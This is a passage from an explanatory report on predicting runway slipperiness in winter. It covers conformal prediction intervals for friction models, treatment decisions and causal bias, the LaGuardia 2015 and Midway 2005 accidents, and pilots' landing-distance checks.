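3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and pick number *k* = (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up, where *N* is the number of calibration landings and *ε* is the share of misses the user will accept.
4. Add this error to each new prediction and subtract it to get the two ends of the interval.

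Suppose nine calibration landings have errors of 0.004, 0.009, 0.013, 0.018, 0.022, 0.027, 0.034, 0.045 and 0.071. For an 80% interval, *k* = 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth error is 0.045. A prediction of 0.12 therefore gets an interval from 0.075 to 0.165. For 90%, *k* is 9 and the interval runs from 0.049 to 0.191. For 95%, *k* would be 10, but there are only nine errors, so the method cannot give a finite interval.

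The method works because the new error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so it has an 80% chance of being no larger than the eighth calibration error. This requires the landings to be exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect the probabilities. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses the same ranking rule to decide when to alert, and lets users choose the miss rate they will accept.

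In this simple version, every interval has the same width. To make the width depend on the weather, developers can use the calibration set to correct the two predicted quantiles. If the quantiles are 0.08 and 0.16 and the correction adds 0.01 on each side, the interval is 0.07 to 0.17. Berk's 80% intervals also vary in width, extending ±2.6 °C on average when the forecast was above freezing and ±4.7 °C when it was at or below freezing.

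Researchers have started to use conformal prediction elsewhere in aviation. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol et al., 2025) applies it to the position of a runway in images from a landing system's camera. None of these aviation systems predicts friction.

Exchangeability is the main difficulty for runways. Aircraft that land minutes apart in the same snowstorm are likely to have similar errors, so 100 such landings provide much less information than 100 landings in different storms. If developers pick the calibration landings at random, many will closely resemble training landings, and the intervals will be too narrow for the next storm. Yi and Seo warn that random splits can make a model look better than it is, so they also tested theirs on entire stations, dates and winters left out of training. Midtfjord and colleagues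 divided the Oslo landings into ten parts but do not say whether they kept storms or winters together, so their published errors may be somewhat too small.

Berk tried to remove the dependence between days with a formula that predicts part of each error from the previous day's error, and built the intervals from only the remainder. But the previous day's error isn't known two weeks in advance, so the forecast error includes both the part carried over from that day and the remainder. If 60% of each error carries over to the next day, forecast errors vary 25% more than the remainders. The intervals may therefore be too narrow, and Berk does not report how often they contained the actual temperatures.

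### Rare slippery cases

A 90% guarantee is an average over all landings. Suppose a test has 1,000 friction-limited landings, 100 of them with poor braking. If the intervals contain the true friction in 855 of the 900 other landings but only 45 of the 100 poor ones, they still reach 90% overall. An airport that relied on that figure would have wrong intervals for more than half of the landings with poor braking, which are the ones that matter most.

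This is a realistic risk because models tend to predict values too close to the average when they have few extreme cases to learn from. *Uncertainty-Aware Pavement Roughness Forecasting Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2025) similarly says that errors in predictions about road surfaces tend to increase in extreme or underrepresented conditions, which average accuracy does not show.

Class-conditional conformal prediction calibrates each class separately. For the classification model, developers would take only past slippery landings and sort them by predicted probability, from highest to lowest. With 999 such landings and an accepted miss rate of 5%, *k* is 950, so the system warns whenever a new probability is at least as high as the 950th in the list. If the landings are exchangeable, it will warn before at least 95% of slippery landings, however rare they are. The guarantee covers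 only sensitivity, so most warnings could still be false.

The regression model needs a different approach because nobody knows the true friction before a landing. Developers can only group landings by what they know in advance, such as the type of contamination or the predicted friction. Berk similarly grouped the days by forecast temperature instead of actual temperature. For runways, this could guarantee 90% coverage among landings where the model predicts "poor" friction, but not among those where the friction is actually poor, because a poor runway that the model predicts to be "good" would be in the "good" group.

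Smaller groups also need wider intervals. A 90% interval requires at least nine calibration landings per group, and a 99% interval at least 99. At these minimums, the largest error sets the width, so one unusual landing could make the interval too wide to be useful.

Time-adaptive methods adjust the intervals as new results arrive. A common rule is

*ε*ₜ₊₁ = *ε*ₜ + *γ*(*ε* − miss)

where *ε* is the target miss rate, *ε*ₜ is the rate currently used to set the width, *γ* controls the speed of adjustment, and "miss" is 1 if the true value fell outside the last interval and 0 if it did not. With a target of 10% and *γ* = 0.05, a miss lowers the rate from 10% to 5.5%, which widens the next interval. A hit raises it from 10% to 10.5%. Over a long period, the share of misses approaches 10% even if the weather or the runway treatment changes.

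At an airport, however, the necessary feedback is mostly missing because few landings are friction-limited. If the interval ends at 0.17 and a pilot uses 0.20 without reaching the limit, the interval was wrong, but if the pilot uses only 0.08, nobody can tell whether it was. The rule could therefore barely adjust the interval's width during weeks of good weather, leaving it outdated when the next snowstorm starts. The rule's long-run average could also hide a run of misses during that storm.

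### An interval for the Oslo example

For Oslo's west runway on the evening of 8 February 2018, the regression model predicted a coefficient of 0.1198, or "medium". The model is far less precise than four decimals suggest. Norwegian investigators found a similar problem with measured friction: users relied on the measurements to a higher accuracy than the official guidance recommended. FlightGlobal reported the investigators' warning that combining uncertain friction and wind data can give pilots "a false feeling that they are using scientific data".

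The model's root mean square error (RMSE) was 0.0332. This is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors count more than they do in the ordinary average. If the errors are roughly normal and centred on zero, 90% of them lie within 1.645 RMSEs:

0.1198 ± 1.645 × 0.0332 = 0.065 to 0.174

The interval runs from "poor" to "medium to good". The same assumptions give a probability for each grade:

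| Braking action | Probability if the landing is friction-limited |
|---|---|
| Nil | 2% |
| Poor | 7% |
| Poor to medium | 19% |
| Medium | 54% |
| Medium to good | 17% |
| Good | 1% |

"Medium" is the most likely grade, but there is almost a 50% chance that the actual grade is different. For safety, only the lower end of the coefficient's likely range matters. A one-sided calculation gives a 90% chance that the coefficient is above 0.077, just over the limit for "poor".

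The normal distribution seems to be a reasonable approximation, because it roughly reproduces two published figures. With normal errors, an RMSE of 0.0332 would imply a mean absolute error of 0.0265, close to the reported 0.0254. The table also gives a 90% chance that the actual grade is within one step of "medium", and the model was within one step in 93% of all friction-limited landings.

Neither figure shows whether 0.0332 is the typical error for 8 mm of dry snow on ice near 0 °C. The probability of "poor" or worse is 8.9% with that error, but it would be about 1% with an error of 0.020 and 16% with an error of 0.045. Oslo's test results for similar landings would show the typical error in these conditions, but the paper gives only the overall average.

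### One probability of "poor or worse"

The 8.9% applies only if the landing is friction-limited. To get the probability for any landing, one also needs the classification model, which predicts the chance *S* that the landing is friction-limited with a coefficient of 0.15 or less. A coefficient of 0.075 or less always meets that condition, so the two models combine as follows:

P(friction-limited and 0.075 or less) = *S* × P(0.075 or less)/P(0.15 or less)

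Both probabilities on the right come from the regression model and assume a friction-limited landing. Here they are 8.9% and 81.9%, so the result is 0.108 × *S*. Dividing by 81.9% removes the classification model's 0.15 limit, which would otherwise count twice in the hurdle formula.

The 60% on the proposed screen is *S* after rescaling, with 50% standing for the average of 2.47%. The researchers do not give the rescaling formula, and the result depends heavily on it.

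| Meaning of the 60% | *S* | Chance of a friction-limited landing | Chance of "poor or worse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All odds multiplied by the same number | 3.7% | 4.5% | 0.4% |
| The range from 2.47% to 100% stretched evenly over 50% to 100% | 22% | 27% | 2.4% |
| Mistaken for the actual probability | 60% | 73% | 6.5% |

Someone who took the 60% literally could overestimate the danger by a factor of about 16. An airport using the system would have the original probability, so it could avoid this problem.

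The calculation also depends on these assumptions:

- The classification model is well calibrated at this probability.
- The regression model has no bias in this weather, and its errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.0332.
- The friction values calculated from the flight recordings are correct on average.
- The two models are consistent with each other, although the researchers trained them separately. If *S* were above 81.9%, the formula would give a chance of a friction-limited landing above 100%, so at least one model would have to be wrong.
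- No ordinary landing takes place on a runway with a coefficient of 0.075 or less.

The last assumption matters most if the airport wants to know about the runway and not just the next landing. Suppose the chance of a friction-limited landing is 4.5%, and one in 200 ordinary landings in this weather takes place on a runway that poor. Those ordinary landings add 95.5% × 0.5%, or about 0.5 percentage points, which raises the result from 0.4% to 0.9%.

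## From the prediction to closing, treating or reporting a runway

An airport operator needs more than the predicted chance that a runway is slippery to decide whether to sweep it. The operator also needs to know how long each action takes, what it costs, when the rules require closure, and what assumptions about treatment were used in the prediction.

### The operator's options

Aircraft can't use a runway while crews clear snow from it. *Runway Excursion During Landing* (2016), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), records how long this took at New York's LaGuardia Airport on 5 March 2015. A team with plows and brooms spent 29 minutes on a 2,135-metre runway and made two and a half round trips, at about 12 minutes each. Controllers told an arriving flight to wait in a holding pattern.

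Preparing runways in winter can take a lot of work. Oslo Airport can have up to 75 vehicles and as many staff at work on a day of heavy snow, according to Craig, who interviewed an Avinor executive for *Airports International* in 2020. Oslo's director of airside operations told Passenger Terminal Today that crews prepared the runways 814 times in one winter.

Inspections are cheaper but also take time on the runway. In Ireland, staff measure the snow with a rod every 300 metres and average the depths for each third of the runway, according to AirNav Ireland (2026), the country's air navigation service. SINTEF calls the cost of runway chemicals significant but gives no amount. The chemicals also pollute, and Avinor needs discharge permits to spread formate, an organic salt.

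Lowering the condition code costs the airport almost nothing directly, but it can keep aircraft from landing. At LaGuardia, a controller asked two crews whether they could land with poor braking, and both said no. They accepted the runway only after another aircraft reported good braking.

| Action | Suited to | Main cost | Most useful prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Doubt about the last report | A gap in traffic | Probability that the runway is slippery |
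| Plow and sweep | Loose snow and slush | Closure while crews work | When the snow will reach a given depth |
| Spread chemicals | Wet pavement that may freeze | Money and pollution | When the surface will freeze |
| Spread sand | Ice and compacted snow | Worse grip on bare or wet pavement | Friction with and without sand |
| Lower the code | Worse grip than the surface suggests | Some aircraft cannot land | Friction estimate and its lower limit |
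| Switch runways | Better grip on the other runway | Possible crosswind or tailwind | Friction on both runways |
| Close | Almost no braking | No landings | Probability of very low friction |

### When a runway has to close

According to Werfelman, an American airport operator that has closed a runway because of nil braking can reopen it only after finding that braking is no longer nil. European rules give airports more discretion. A regulation in the Official Journal of the European Union (2024) calls on operators to establish procedures for suspending or closing runway operations. In Ireland, each operator sets its own criteria for closing and reopening, so a closure warning there would have to use that operator's limit.

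Pilot reports can also force a decision. A guide from the National Academies Press describes the American practice of assessing a runway after two "poor" reports in a row, unless the airport monitors friction continuously. Minneapolis keeps its friction vehicle ready on the airfield for this purpose.

The American rule requires closing a runway when braking is nil, so a predicted 12% chance of nil braking does not trigger it. An operator may still close the runway early as a precaution, and the thresholds given earlier for each action can help with that decision. Otherwise, the prediction's main use is to get an inspector onto the runway sooner.

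### Where each prediction fits in

The probability of a slippery runway is most useful between inspections. Midtfjord and colleagues report that Oslo issues runway reports only once or a few times a day. If the probability was 2% at the last inspection and has since risen to 8%, the published report may no longer describe the runway's condition accurately.

Staff start from the surface condition when they assign a condition code, though the friction estimate can also suggest one. In the Oslo example from 8 February 2018, the regression model predicted medium braking, which corresponds to a 3. But the snow lay on ice, so today's matrix would give a 0 to any third of the runway that was more than a quarter covered. By the rough calculation in the previous section, 28% of friction-limited landings with this estimate would have worse than medium braking, which is too great a risk to justify raising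 the code to a 3 without other evidence. An estimate below the matrix's value is easier to use, because staff may lower any code.

The estimate is also a single coefficient for the whole landing, while the airport reports a code for each third of the runway. One coefficient cannot show how braking varies along the runway. For example, the first crew to land at LaGuardia after the clearing reported medium braking where they touched down and poor braking near their exit.

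Treatment depends on a forecast. LaGuardia's managers met at 18:00 the day before the storm and ordered the highest level of readiness from 06:00. Overnight, crews spread solid chemicals and sand ahead of the expected snowfall. Once snow began to build up, they stopped using chemicals because the brooms would have swept them away. A model that uses only current weather would have been too late to inform the readiness order or the overnight treatment.

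### LaGuardia 2015: a two-hour-old report

At 11:02 that morning, a Delta Air Lines MD-88 landed at LaGuardia in snow and ran off the left side of the runway. It hit the perimeter fence and stopped with its nose on an embankment beside Flushing Bay. Of the 127 passengers, 29 had minor injuries.

The airport had issued its latest notice for the runway at 09:03, reporting a quarter of an inch (6 mm) of wet snow. Crews cleared the runway from 10:06 to 10:35, but the airport did not issue a new notice. The recorded broadcast for pilots still gave an observation from 09:04. The Delta crew had calculated that they could land only if braking was good, and two earlier aircraft had reported good braking. When they came out of the clouds, they were surprised to see a white runway.

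The NTSB found that the runway had enough friction to stop the aircraft, and that the captain lost directional control by using too much reverse thrust, which makes the rudder less effective on this type of aircraft. The old notice did not cause the accident, but uncertainty about the runway had added to the captain's stress, which the investigators list as a contributing factor.

The depth in the notice was also about right, though partly by luck. The investigators estimated that a quarter of an inch (6 mm) of snow covered the runway when the aircraft touched down. Snow had fallen at about 0.4 inches (10 mm) per hour before the accident and 0.75 inches (19 mm) per hour around the time of landing. If snow builds up on the runway as fast as beside it, a clean runway has 3 mm after 9 to 18 minutes, and the code then drops from 5 to 3 under today's matrix. After 27 minutes, the time between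 the clearing and the accident, the depth would be 5 to 9 mm.

Crews could not have kept the snow below 3 mm without closing the runway most of the time. At the higher snowfall rate, they would have had to return after nine minutes, and with 29 minutes for each clearing, the runway would have been open about a quarter of the time. In such weather, an airport may have to accept a lower code and make sure pilots hear about it quickly.

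Airport staff defended the old notice as cautious. They said the snow never exceeded the published depth, and one manager thought it safer to report a quarter of an inch than to say that the pavement was visible. The notice was reasonable as an upper limit on depth, but a pilot who reads a two-hour-old notice cannot tell whether anyone has checked the runway since. The FAA's circular required a new report after plowing and advised against landings until the airport had issued one. However, the FAA's inspector for LaGuardia agreed with the staff that the old notice could stand. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to define which changes require a new notice.

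LaGuardia later agreed to update its notices at least every hour in winter operations. That would still be too slow for the snowfall on the day of the accident, when the code could have changed within minutes. A model could help by estimating when the last report will stop being valid, but it would have to know when crews last cleared the runway, because the snow on a cleared runway can be much shallower than the total snowfall. By 10:51, 2.7 inches of snow had fallen at LaGuardia, about ten times the depth on the runway when the Delta aircraft landed.

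### What a treatment would do

The Oslo models predict how slippery the runway will be if crews treat it as they did from 2009 to 2019. The operator wants to know what would happen if crews sanded it now, waited half an hour or did nothing. A model that predicts slipperiness well under past treatment practices can still be badly wrong about the effects of these choices.

Sand is the clearest example. The Oslo classification model predicts a higher probability of a slippery landing when there is sand on the runway, perhaps only because crews sand slippery runways. Midtfjord and colleagues say that sand can increase friction on a solid layer but make the highest levels of friction harder to reach, and they suggest that sanding may not always help. The model's result is weak evidence against sanding, because the way crews choose which runways to sand could produce the same result even if sand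 always helped.

Let *F*₁ be the friction a runway would have with sand and *F*₀ the friction it would have without. The difference in average friction between sanded and unsanded runways has two parts:

E(*F*₁ | sanded) − E(*F*₀ | unsanded) = E(*F*₁ − *F*₀ | sanded) + [E(*F*₀ | sanded) − E(*F*₀ | unsanded)]

The first term on the right is the effect of the sand. The part in brackets is the difference that would have existed even without sand, because crews chose to sand the worse runways.

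Suppose an airport has ice on 100 evenings, and the runway reports describe it the same way every time. But the crews can see that the ice is polished on half of those evenings and rough on the other half.

| Ice | Evenings | Evenings with sand | Friction without sand | Friction with sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished | 50 | 40 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Rough | 50 | 10 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Sand raises friction by 0.03 on every runway. But the crews sanded the more slippery runways, where, without sand, friction would have averaged 0.048 lower than on the others. Average friction is therefore still 0.018 lower on the sanded runways (0.106, against 0.124 on the others), so sand seems to reduce friction.

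The effect of sand also varies with the surface. Aviation Week reports that Norwegian crews sometimes wet the sand with hot water so that it freezes to the ice like sandpaper. According to maintenance staff, sand on bare or wet pavement reduces grip. A model input that records only whether sand is present combines these opposite effects.

SHAP values do not solve the problem. Midtfjord and colleagues calculate them with the "do" operator, which in causal inference denotes setting a variable by intervention, but here the intervention changes an input to the model, not the runway. They still suggest that operators could use the explanations to see which maintenance would make the runway less slippery, though an operator who followed this advice literally might stop sanding.

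A low predicted probability can be misleading too. Suppose that in one type of snowfall, 2% of landings are slippery if crews have swept the runway and 60% if they have not. If crews swept on 95 of 100 past occasions, the model predicts 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 60%, or about 5%. If a supervisor sees 5% and decides not to sweep, the probability of a slippery landing is 60%. The error is largest where crews have swept most consistently, because the training data include almost no unswept runways in that weather.

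### How to measure the effect

To measure a treatment's effect, an airport needs to record the runway's state just beforehand, what the crews did and when, and how landings went afterwards. Avinor has some of this information. Craig reports that a system at Oslo and Bergen airports logs where and when crews spread chemicals. But sensors can measure the thickness of the water film but not the amount of chemical left in it hours later, according to Interreg's *Sensorteknologi for smart Avising (SENAVIS)* (2024), a description of a Nordic research project.

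Better records would reduce the bias but not remove it, because crews also react to things nobody writes down. A randomized trial would remove it. No airport could leave an icy runway untreated for an experiment, but supervisors may sometimes have two acceptable options, such as spreading chemicals now or in 20 minutes, and could choose between them at random. Oslo could also give its two runways different treatments in the same storm and swap the treatments in the next.

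The trial should compare the share of all landings that were slippery, not the average friction in friction-limited landings. A treatment that works makes friction-limited landings rarer, but the rest may happen in the worst weather, so their average friction could make the treatment look useless.

Suppose 10% of landings are slippery after one treatment and 7% after another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, a trial would need about 1,350 landings per treatment if landings were independent. But landings after the same application share the same weather, so the trial would need more. With 25 landings after each application and a correlation of 0.05 between them, it would need about 3,000 landings per treatment, or 120 applications of each. Crews at Oslo prepared the runways 814 times in one winter, so a trial of this size seems feasible if supervisors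 are undecided often enough.

### How warnings change the training data

A model that influences treatment also changes the data used to train the next model. Suppose a certain type of wet snowfall makes 20% of landings slippery on untreated runways. The model triggers a warning each time, the crews sweep, and the share falls to 2%. When the airport retrains the model on that winter's data, the predicted probability for this weather drops to 2%, which is below Oslo's warning threshold of 2.57%, so the warnings stop. If the crews have come to rely on them, they stop sweeping and the share returns to 20%.

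A test on data from the same winter would not reveal the problem, because 2% was correct for runways that crews had swept. The next retraining might bring the warnings back, so the system could alternate between good and bad winters.

The Oslo data probably already contain some of this effect, since Norwegian airports introduced IRIS during the ten winters the data cover. If alerts from its older models led crews to treat runways, the new models were trained on data from runways that those alerts had helped to keep safe.

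An airport can limit the problem by adding every warning to its treatment records. It can then train one model to predict the untreated surface, and separately estimate the effect of each treatment.

### Systems in use

IRIS has the longest record of use in Norway. The Avinor executive whom Craig interviewed says IRIS helps staff time their maintenance and use fewer chemicals. An Avinor adviser quoted by Eurasia Review says it has contributed significantly to winter operations. Neither article compares closures, chemical use or accidents before and after IRIS, and Avinor also invested heavily in training, so IRIS's effect would be hard to isolate.

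SESAR, the European programme for modernizing air traffic management, has developed similar tools to prevent runway excursions. They combine several sources of data to estimate the runway's condition. One aim is to need fewer inspections. That would free up runway time but also leave fewer observations for checking the estimates.

In *We focus on AI and on employees who use the tool*, Avinor describes newer work in which AI will support decisions about runway chemicals. Staff now often make these decisions from experience, and Avinor says it does not aim to replace staff. It gives no results. BCG, which worked on the trial model, sees a "substantial opportunity" to reduce chemical use but gives no figure.

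BCG also does not explain how the model predicts the runway's condition without chemicals. If the model learned this from times when crews left the runway untreated, its predictions could be too optimistic, because crews tend to do so when the runway is safer. The airport would then use too few chemicals and could mistake the savings for a success until a runway froze. SINTEF plans to take field measurements for its own chemical models, and these could provide a better basis for the predictions.

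Denver International Airport has used runway forecasts from NCAR since 2008. *NSF NCAR technologies keep travelers on the move* (Hosansky, 2025) reports that the forecasts now extend up to 72 hours ahead and include AI-based simulations of how slick the runways are. The airport has signed a five-year contract to continue the work. Hosansky, writing for NCAR, presents the contract as a sign of success but gives no accuracy figures.

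The Denver system also includes a heat balance model, which calculates the pavement's temperature from the heat it gains and loses. Such a calculation can predict when a surface would freeze without treatment, even if crews have always treated it in that weather. The friction model is less suited to this because it relies on correlations between the weather and the moisture that builds up on pavement.

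## From the runway report to the pilot's decision to land

Pilots normally see only the condition codes in the runway report, not the output of a runway model. If the codes mean the runway is too short for their aircraft, they wait for better conditions, use another runway or divert to another airport.

### The landing-distance check

Airlines make a first calculation before departure. According to the NTSB's *Runway Overrun and Collision, Southwest Airlines Flight 1248* (2007), American rules multiply the distance that test pilots achieved on a dry runway by 1.67, or by 1.92 for a wet runway. The weather can change during the flight, so crews check again before landing. Under the CAA's *AMC1 CAT.OP.MPA.300 Approach and landing conditions*, from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, they do this when they get the latest weather and runway reports, usually around the start of the descent. They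 need to know:

- the condition code and the type and depth of contamination on the part of the runway they will use
- the wind, temperature and air pressure
- the aircraft's weight and flap setting
- the autobrake setting, which determines how quickly the brakes try to slow the aircraft, and the planned reverse thrust

The CAA's *GM2 CAT.OP.MPA.303*, guidance on the same check, lists further items from the runway report, including drifting snow, loose sand and any reduction in the runway's length.

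A program on a cockpit tablet or laptop combines these inputs with performance data for the aircraft. In simplified form, it calculates

landing distance = *A* + *v*²/(2*a*)

where *A* is the distance from the start of the runway to the touchdown point, *v* is the speed over the ground at touchdown, and *a* is the average deceleration from the brakes, air drag and reverse thrust. A lower condition code reduces *a*. A tailwind increases *v*, which matters more than it may seem because the formula squares it.

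The crew then adds a safety margin. Under the CAA's *In-flight check of the landing distance at time of arrival*, airline pilots may continue an approach only if the runway is at least 15% longer than the calculated landing distance. EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Air Operations* (2021) contains the same rule for the European Union. In the United States, the FAA's *Landing Performance Assessments at Time of Arrival* is only advisory. For some older aircraft without suitable performance data, the FAA lets crews multiply the dry-runway distance by a factor that already includes the 15% margin.

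The 15% margin comes from earlier rules, such as the increase from 1.67 to 1.92 for wet runways. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) reports FAA testimony that no specific study had substantiated the figure. The NTSB still wanted the margin because many airlines had none.

If the runway is too short, the crew can plan for stronger braking or more reverse thrust. They can also wait for plows to clear the snow or for the wind to change, but waiting uses fuel that the aircraft may need to reach another airport. The CAA's *AMC1 NCC.OP.225 Approach and landing conditions*, written for non-commercial operators, therefore advises crews to work out beforehand how much loss of friction they could accept. They can then decide quickly if a new report arrives late in the approach.

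### What one step of the code costs

The NTSB's calculations for a Boeing 737-700 at Chicago Midway show how much braking action affects stopping distance. The crew had entered a landing weight of 119,700 pounds (54 tonnes), and there was an 8-knot tailwind. According to Boeing's data, the aircraft would have stopped 260 feet beyond the end of the 5,826-foot runway if braking was "fair", the older word for medium, and 2,070 feet beyond it if braking was poor.

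Medium and poor are now codes 3 and 1. The landing distance for code 2 can be estimated by assuming that the aircraft touches down 1,500 feet down the runway and decelerates at a rate halfway between those for codes 3 and 1.

| Code | Braking action | Landing distance | Runway needed with the 15% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Medium | 6,086 ft | 6,999 ft |
| 2 | Medium to poor | about 6,842 ft | 7,868 ft |
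| 1 | Poor | 7,896 ft | 9,080 ft |

Suppose the runway is 7,000 feet long and the reported runway condition code is 3. The landing passes the check by one foot. If the correct code is 2, the aircraft needs 756 feet more than the crew calculated. This reduces the 914-foot margin to 158 feet, so the aircraft still stops on the runway if everything else goes to plan. If the correct code is 1, it runs off the end at about 50 knots.

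The next step down adds even more distance, because braking distance grows faster as deceleration gets smaller. A runway of 7,868 feet is just long enough for a code of 2. If the correct code is 1, this one-step error uses up the whole margin and the aircraft overruns the runway by 28 feet.

If the airport reports a code one step too low, such as a 2 when the correct code is 3, this aircraft cannot use any runway between 6,999 and 7,868 feet long, even though it could land there with the full margin. The crew may burn fuel waiting or divert unnecessarily.

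Errors of this size are common. In friction-limited landings at Oslo, about one in eight of the inspectors' grades was at least two steps too high or too low. The distances in the table are from 2005, and current ones would differ somewhat. Manufacturers can now use standard braking coefficients, which the FAA working group gives as 0.16 for code 3 and 0.08 for code 1.

The margin also has to cover errors unrelated to friction. In a later Southwest Airlines overrun at Burbank, California, the NTSB found that the crew's calculation assumed a 5-knot tailwind, when the actual tailwind was 13 to 18 knots. The aircraft also touched down 1,000 feet farther along the runway than assumed, which alone would exceed the 914-foot margin in the example. In another Southwest incident, in 2011, the NTSB found that the "fair" braking report was accurate, but that the crew had used up the runway by deploying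 the speedbrakes and thrust reversers late.

### The 2005 overrun at Midway

On the evening of 8 December 2005, Southwest flight 1248 approached Midway in snow. The crew waited in a holding pattern while plows cleared the runway. Poor visibility ruled out every other runway, so the crew would have to land with an 8-knot tailwind.

Southwest's cockpit computer could not accept mixed braking reports, so the first officer ran the calculation once for fair braking and once for poor. The computer showed how many feet of runway would remain with each autobrake setting, with a negative number meaning an overrun.

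| Braking entered | Minimum autobrake | Medium autobrake | Maximum autobrake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | −810 | 350 | 560 |
| Poor | −730 | −30 | 40 |

Southwest allowed a landing with any positive margin. The pilots were still uneasy about the 40-foot margin, and they knew that the airline prohibited landing with more than 5 knots of tailwind if braking was poor. They decided to divert if braking was reported as poor along the whole runway or if the tailwind rose above 10 knots.

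The 40 feet depended on two assumptions that the crew did not know about. The screen showed an 8-knot tailwind, but the computer used 5 knots in the calculation because that was the limit for poor braking. With the actual tailwind, the result would have been −260 feet, in white figures on a red background. The screen highlighted the tailwind and displayed the limit, but did not indicate that the computer had used a different wind.

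In the table, the margin with minimum autobrake was 80 feet larger for poor braking than for fair. Poor braking should reduce the margin if the wind is the same, so the lower tailwind in the second calculation probably explains the difference.

The other assumption was about reverse thrust, whose effect the computer included for the 737-700 but not for the two older 737 models that the same pilots flew. The crew thought the computer left it out for all three, so they expected reverse thrust to give them several hundred extra feet. Until a week before the accident, Southwest's manual had incorrectly described how the computer handled reverse thrust in two of three places.

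Southwest's performance data were also more optimistic than Boeing's. For poor braking and an 8-knot tailwind, they gave a landing distance of 6,086 feet, the same as Boeing's data gave for fair braking. With Boeing's data, the computer would have shown a negative margin even for fair braking, and the crew would have had to divert.

During the approach, controllers first described the braking as fair except at the end, where it was poor. Three minutes before touchdown, they reported it as good for the first half and poor for the second. Southwest's policy was to use the worst term in a mixed report. With the tailwind, a rating of poor ruled out the landing. The pilots did not know this policy and seem to have treated the runway as closer to fair. Other Southwest crews had just landed with similar reports, which probably made landing seem acceptable.

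The aircraft touched down at 124 knots. The captain could not move the thrust reverser levers at first and, distracted by using the autobrakes for the first time, did not try again. The first officer began deploying the reversers 15 seconds after touchdown. The aircraft ran off the end at about 50 knots, broke through the airport fence and hit a car on the road outside, killing a child.

The NTSB named the late use of reverse thrust as the probable cause, with the computer's design and the decision not to divert among the contributing factors. Its simulations show how little room for error the crew had:

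| Simulated landing | Runway remaining |
|---|---|
| As it happened | −753 ft |
| As it happened, but with an equal headwind | 584 ft |
| Prompt reverse thrust, Southwest's normal procedure | −1,351 ft |
| Prompt reverse thrust, Boeing's procedure | −531 ft |
| Maximum reverse thrust after 2 seconds, held until the aircraft stopped | 271 ft |

The aircraft would have overrun the runway even if the captain had followed Southwest's normal procedure perfectly. Under that procedure, pilots reduced reverse thrust from 80 knots, but this crew kept it at maximum once they had deployed it. In *SWA Flight 1248 Landing Performance Issues*, a presentation on the investigation, Renze put the best achievable margin at about 4%. The crew could have stopped on the runway, but only with a technique that was not part of their landing calculation.

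### What changed after Midway

Southwest changed its computer to use the actual tailwind, show no margin if the tailwind exceeds the limit, and display how much reverse thrust the calculation assumes. It trained pilots to use the worst part of a mixed report and to practise with autobrakes on dry runways first. It also added the 15% margin, which would have prevented this landing. Southwest's own data gave a distance of 5,266 feet for fair braking, and adding 15% makes it 6,056 feet, which is longer than the runway.

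Other airlines had similar gaps. The FAA's *Southwest Airlines Flight 1248, N471WN* reports that half of the operators surveyed had no policy for checking the landing distance on arrival, even if conditions had worsened since departure. In 2006 the FAA planned to make the check and the 15% margin mandatory, but issued voluntary guidance instead after the industry objected. In 2007 the agency set up the committee whose work led to today's condition codes. Midway also installed a bed of crushable material beyond the runway to stop aircraft that overrun.

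Requiring an arrival check helps only if crews do it. In April 2007, a Pinnacle Airlines jet ran off a snowy runway at Traverse City, Michigan. Pinnacle already required the check, with a 15% margin, but the NTSB found that the crew had not done it and that it would have shown that they needed to divert.

### Braking reports from the aircraft ahead

After Midway, the NTSB also asked the FAA to find out whether airliners could measure braking and pass the results on. Four other Southwest 737s had landed on the same runway in the 21 minutes before the accident. Their flight recorders showed that the available braking was getting worse, and the FAA working group thinks the crew or the airport might have acted differently if they had known.

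The calculation is similar to the one that produced the Oslo training data, but software on the aircraft does it right after landing. Johnsen describes a system from Kongsberg Aeronautical that United Airlines installed on its newer 737s. It detects friction-limited braking and concentrates on the slower part of the landing. It transmits only the braking result, without data that an airline could use to judge the pilots.

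Johnsen, who managed the project for Kongsberg, argues that more precision than the six braking categories would have no practical use, because the manufacturers' landing distances use the same categories. That is reasonable for a single landing calculation. But the exact coefficient would show whether a runway is near the bottom of its category and getting worse, and would be more useful for training a runway model.

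These reports have several limits:

- There may be no useful report until a pilot brakes hard enough to reach the limit of the friction.
- The result describes the runway a few minutes ago, which may be too old in heavy snow.
- The standard coefficient for code 2 depends on speed and can overlap with those for neighbouring codes, so one measurement may fit more than one code.
- A constant error in the calculated thrust or drag affects every report from that type of aircraft.

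In 2019, the FAA working group found two such systems available and in use, one from Airbus and Metron and the other from Aviation Safety Technologies, which supplied the landing data for Travnik and Hansman's cascade. No independent standard existed for testing their accuracy or comparing results between aircraft types. In 2020, the standards organization ASTM published a guide to measuring and reporting friction-limited braking. A common method makes reports easier to compare, but pilots still need to know which aircraft a report came from and how old it is.

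### Onboard overrun warnings

An overrun warning system continually compares the remaining runway with the distance the aircraft needs to stop. Before touchdown, it predicts where the aircraft will land and warns the crew if the runway is too short, so they can abandon the landing. After touchdown, it can use the measured deceleration and prompt the crew to use maximum braking or reverse thrust.

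A 2020 EU regulation requires such systems on large airliners that receive their first individual airworthiness certificate from 1 January 2025. ICAO set a similar requirement for new aircraft from 1 January 2026. Airlines can keep flying older aircraft without them, so the systems will take many years to spread through the fleet.

A warning before touchdown depends on the braking the system assumes, so a system that assumes a wet runway may give no warning before a landing on ice. Measured deceleration solves that problem after touchdown, but by then there is little time. At Midway, starting maximum reverse thrust after 2 seconds would have left 271 feet of runway, while starting it after 15 seconds led to a 753-foot overrun. Each second of delay therefore used about 80 feet on average, so the 271 feet would have allowed only about three more seconds. The system would have had to detect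 the problem and the crew would have had to react within about five seconds of touchdown. Pressing the brakes harder would not have helped much, because the runway could not provide more friction.

### Where the uncertainty disappears

Suppose an airport bases its code partly on a predicted friction coefficient of 0.12, the value from the Oslo example. Information about the prediction's uncertainty is lost in stages on the way to the pilot.

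| Stage | What is passed on | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
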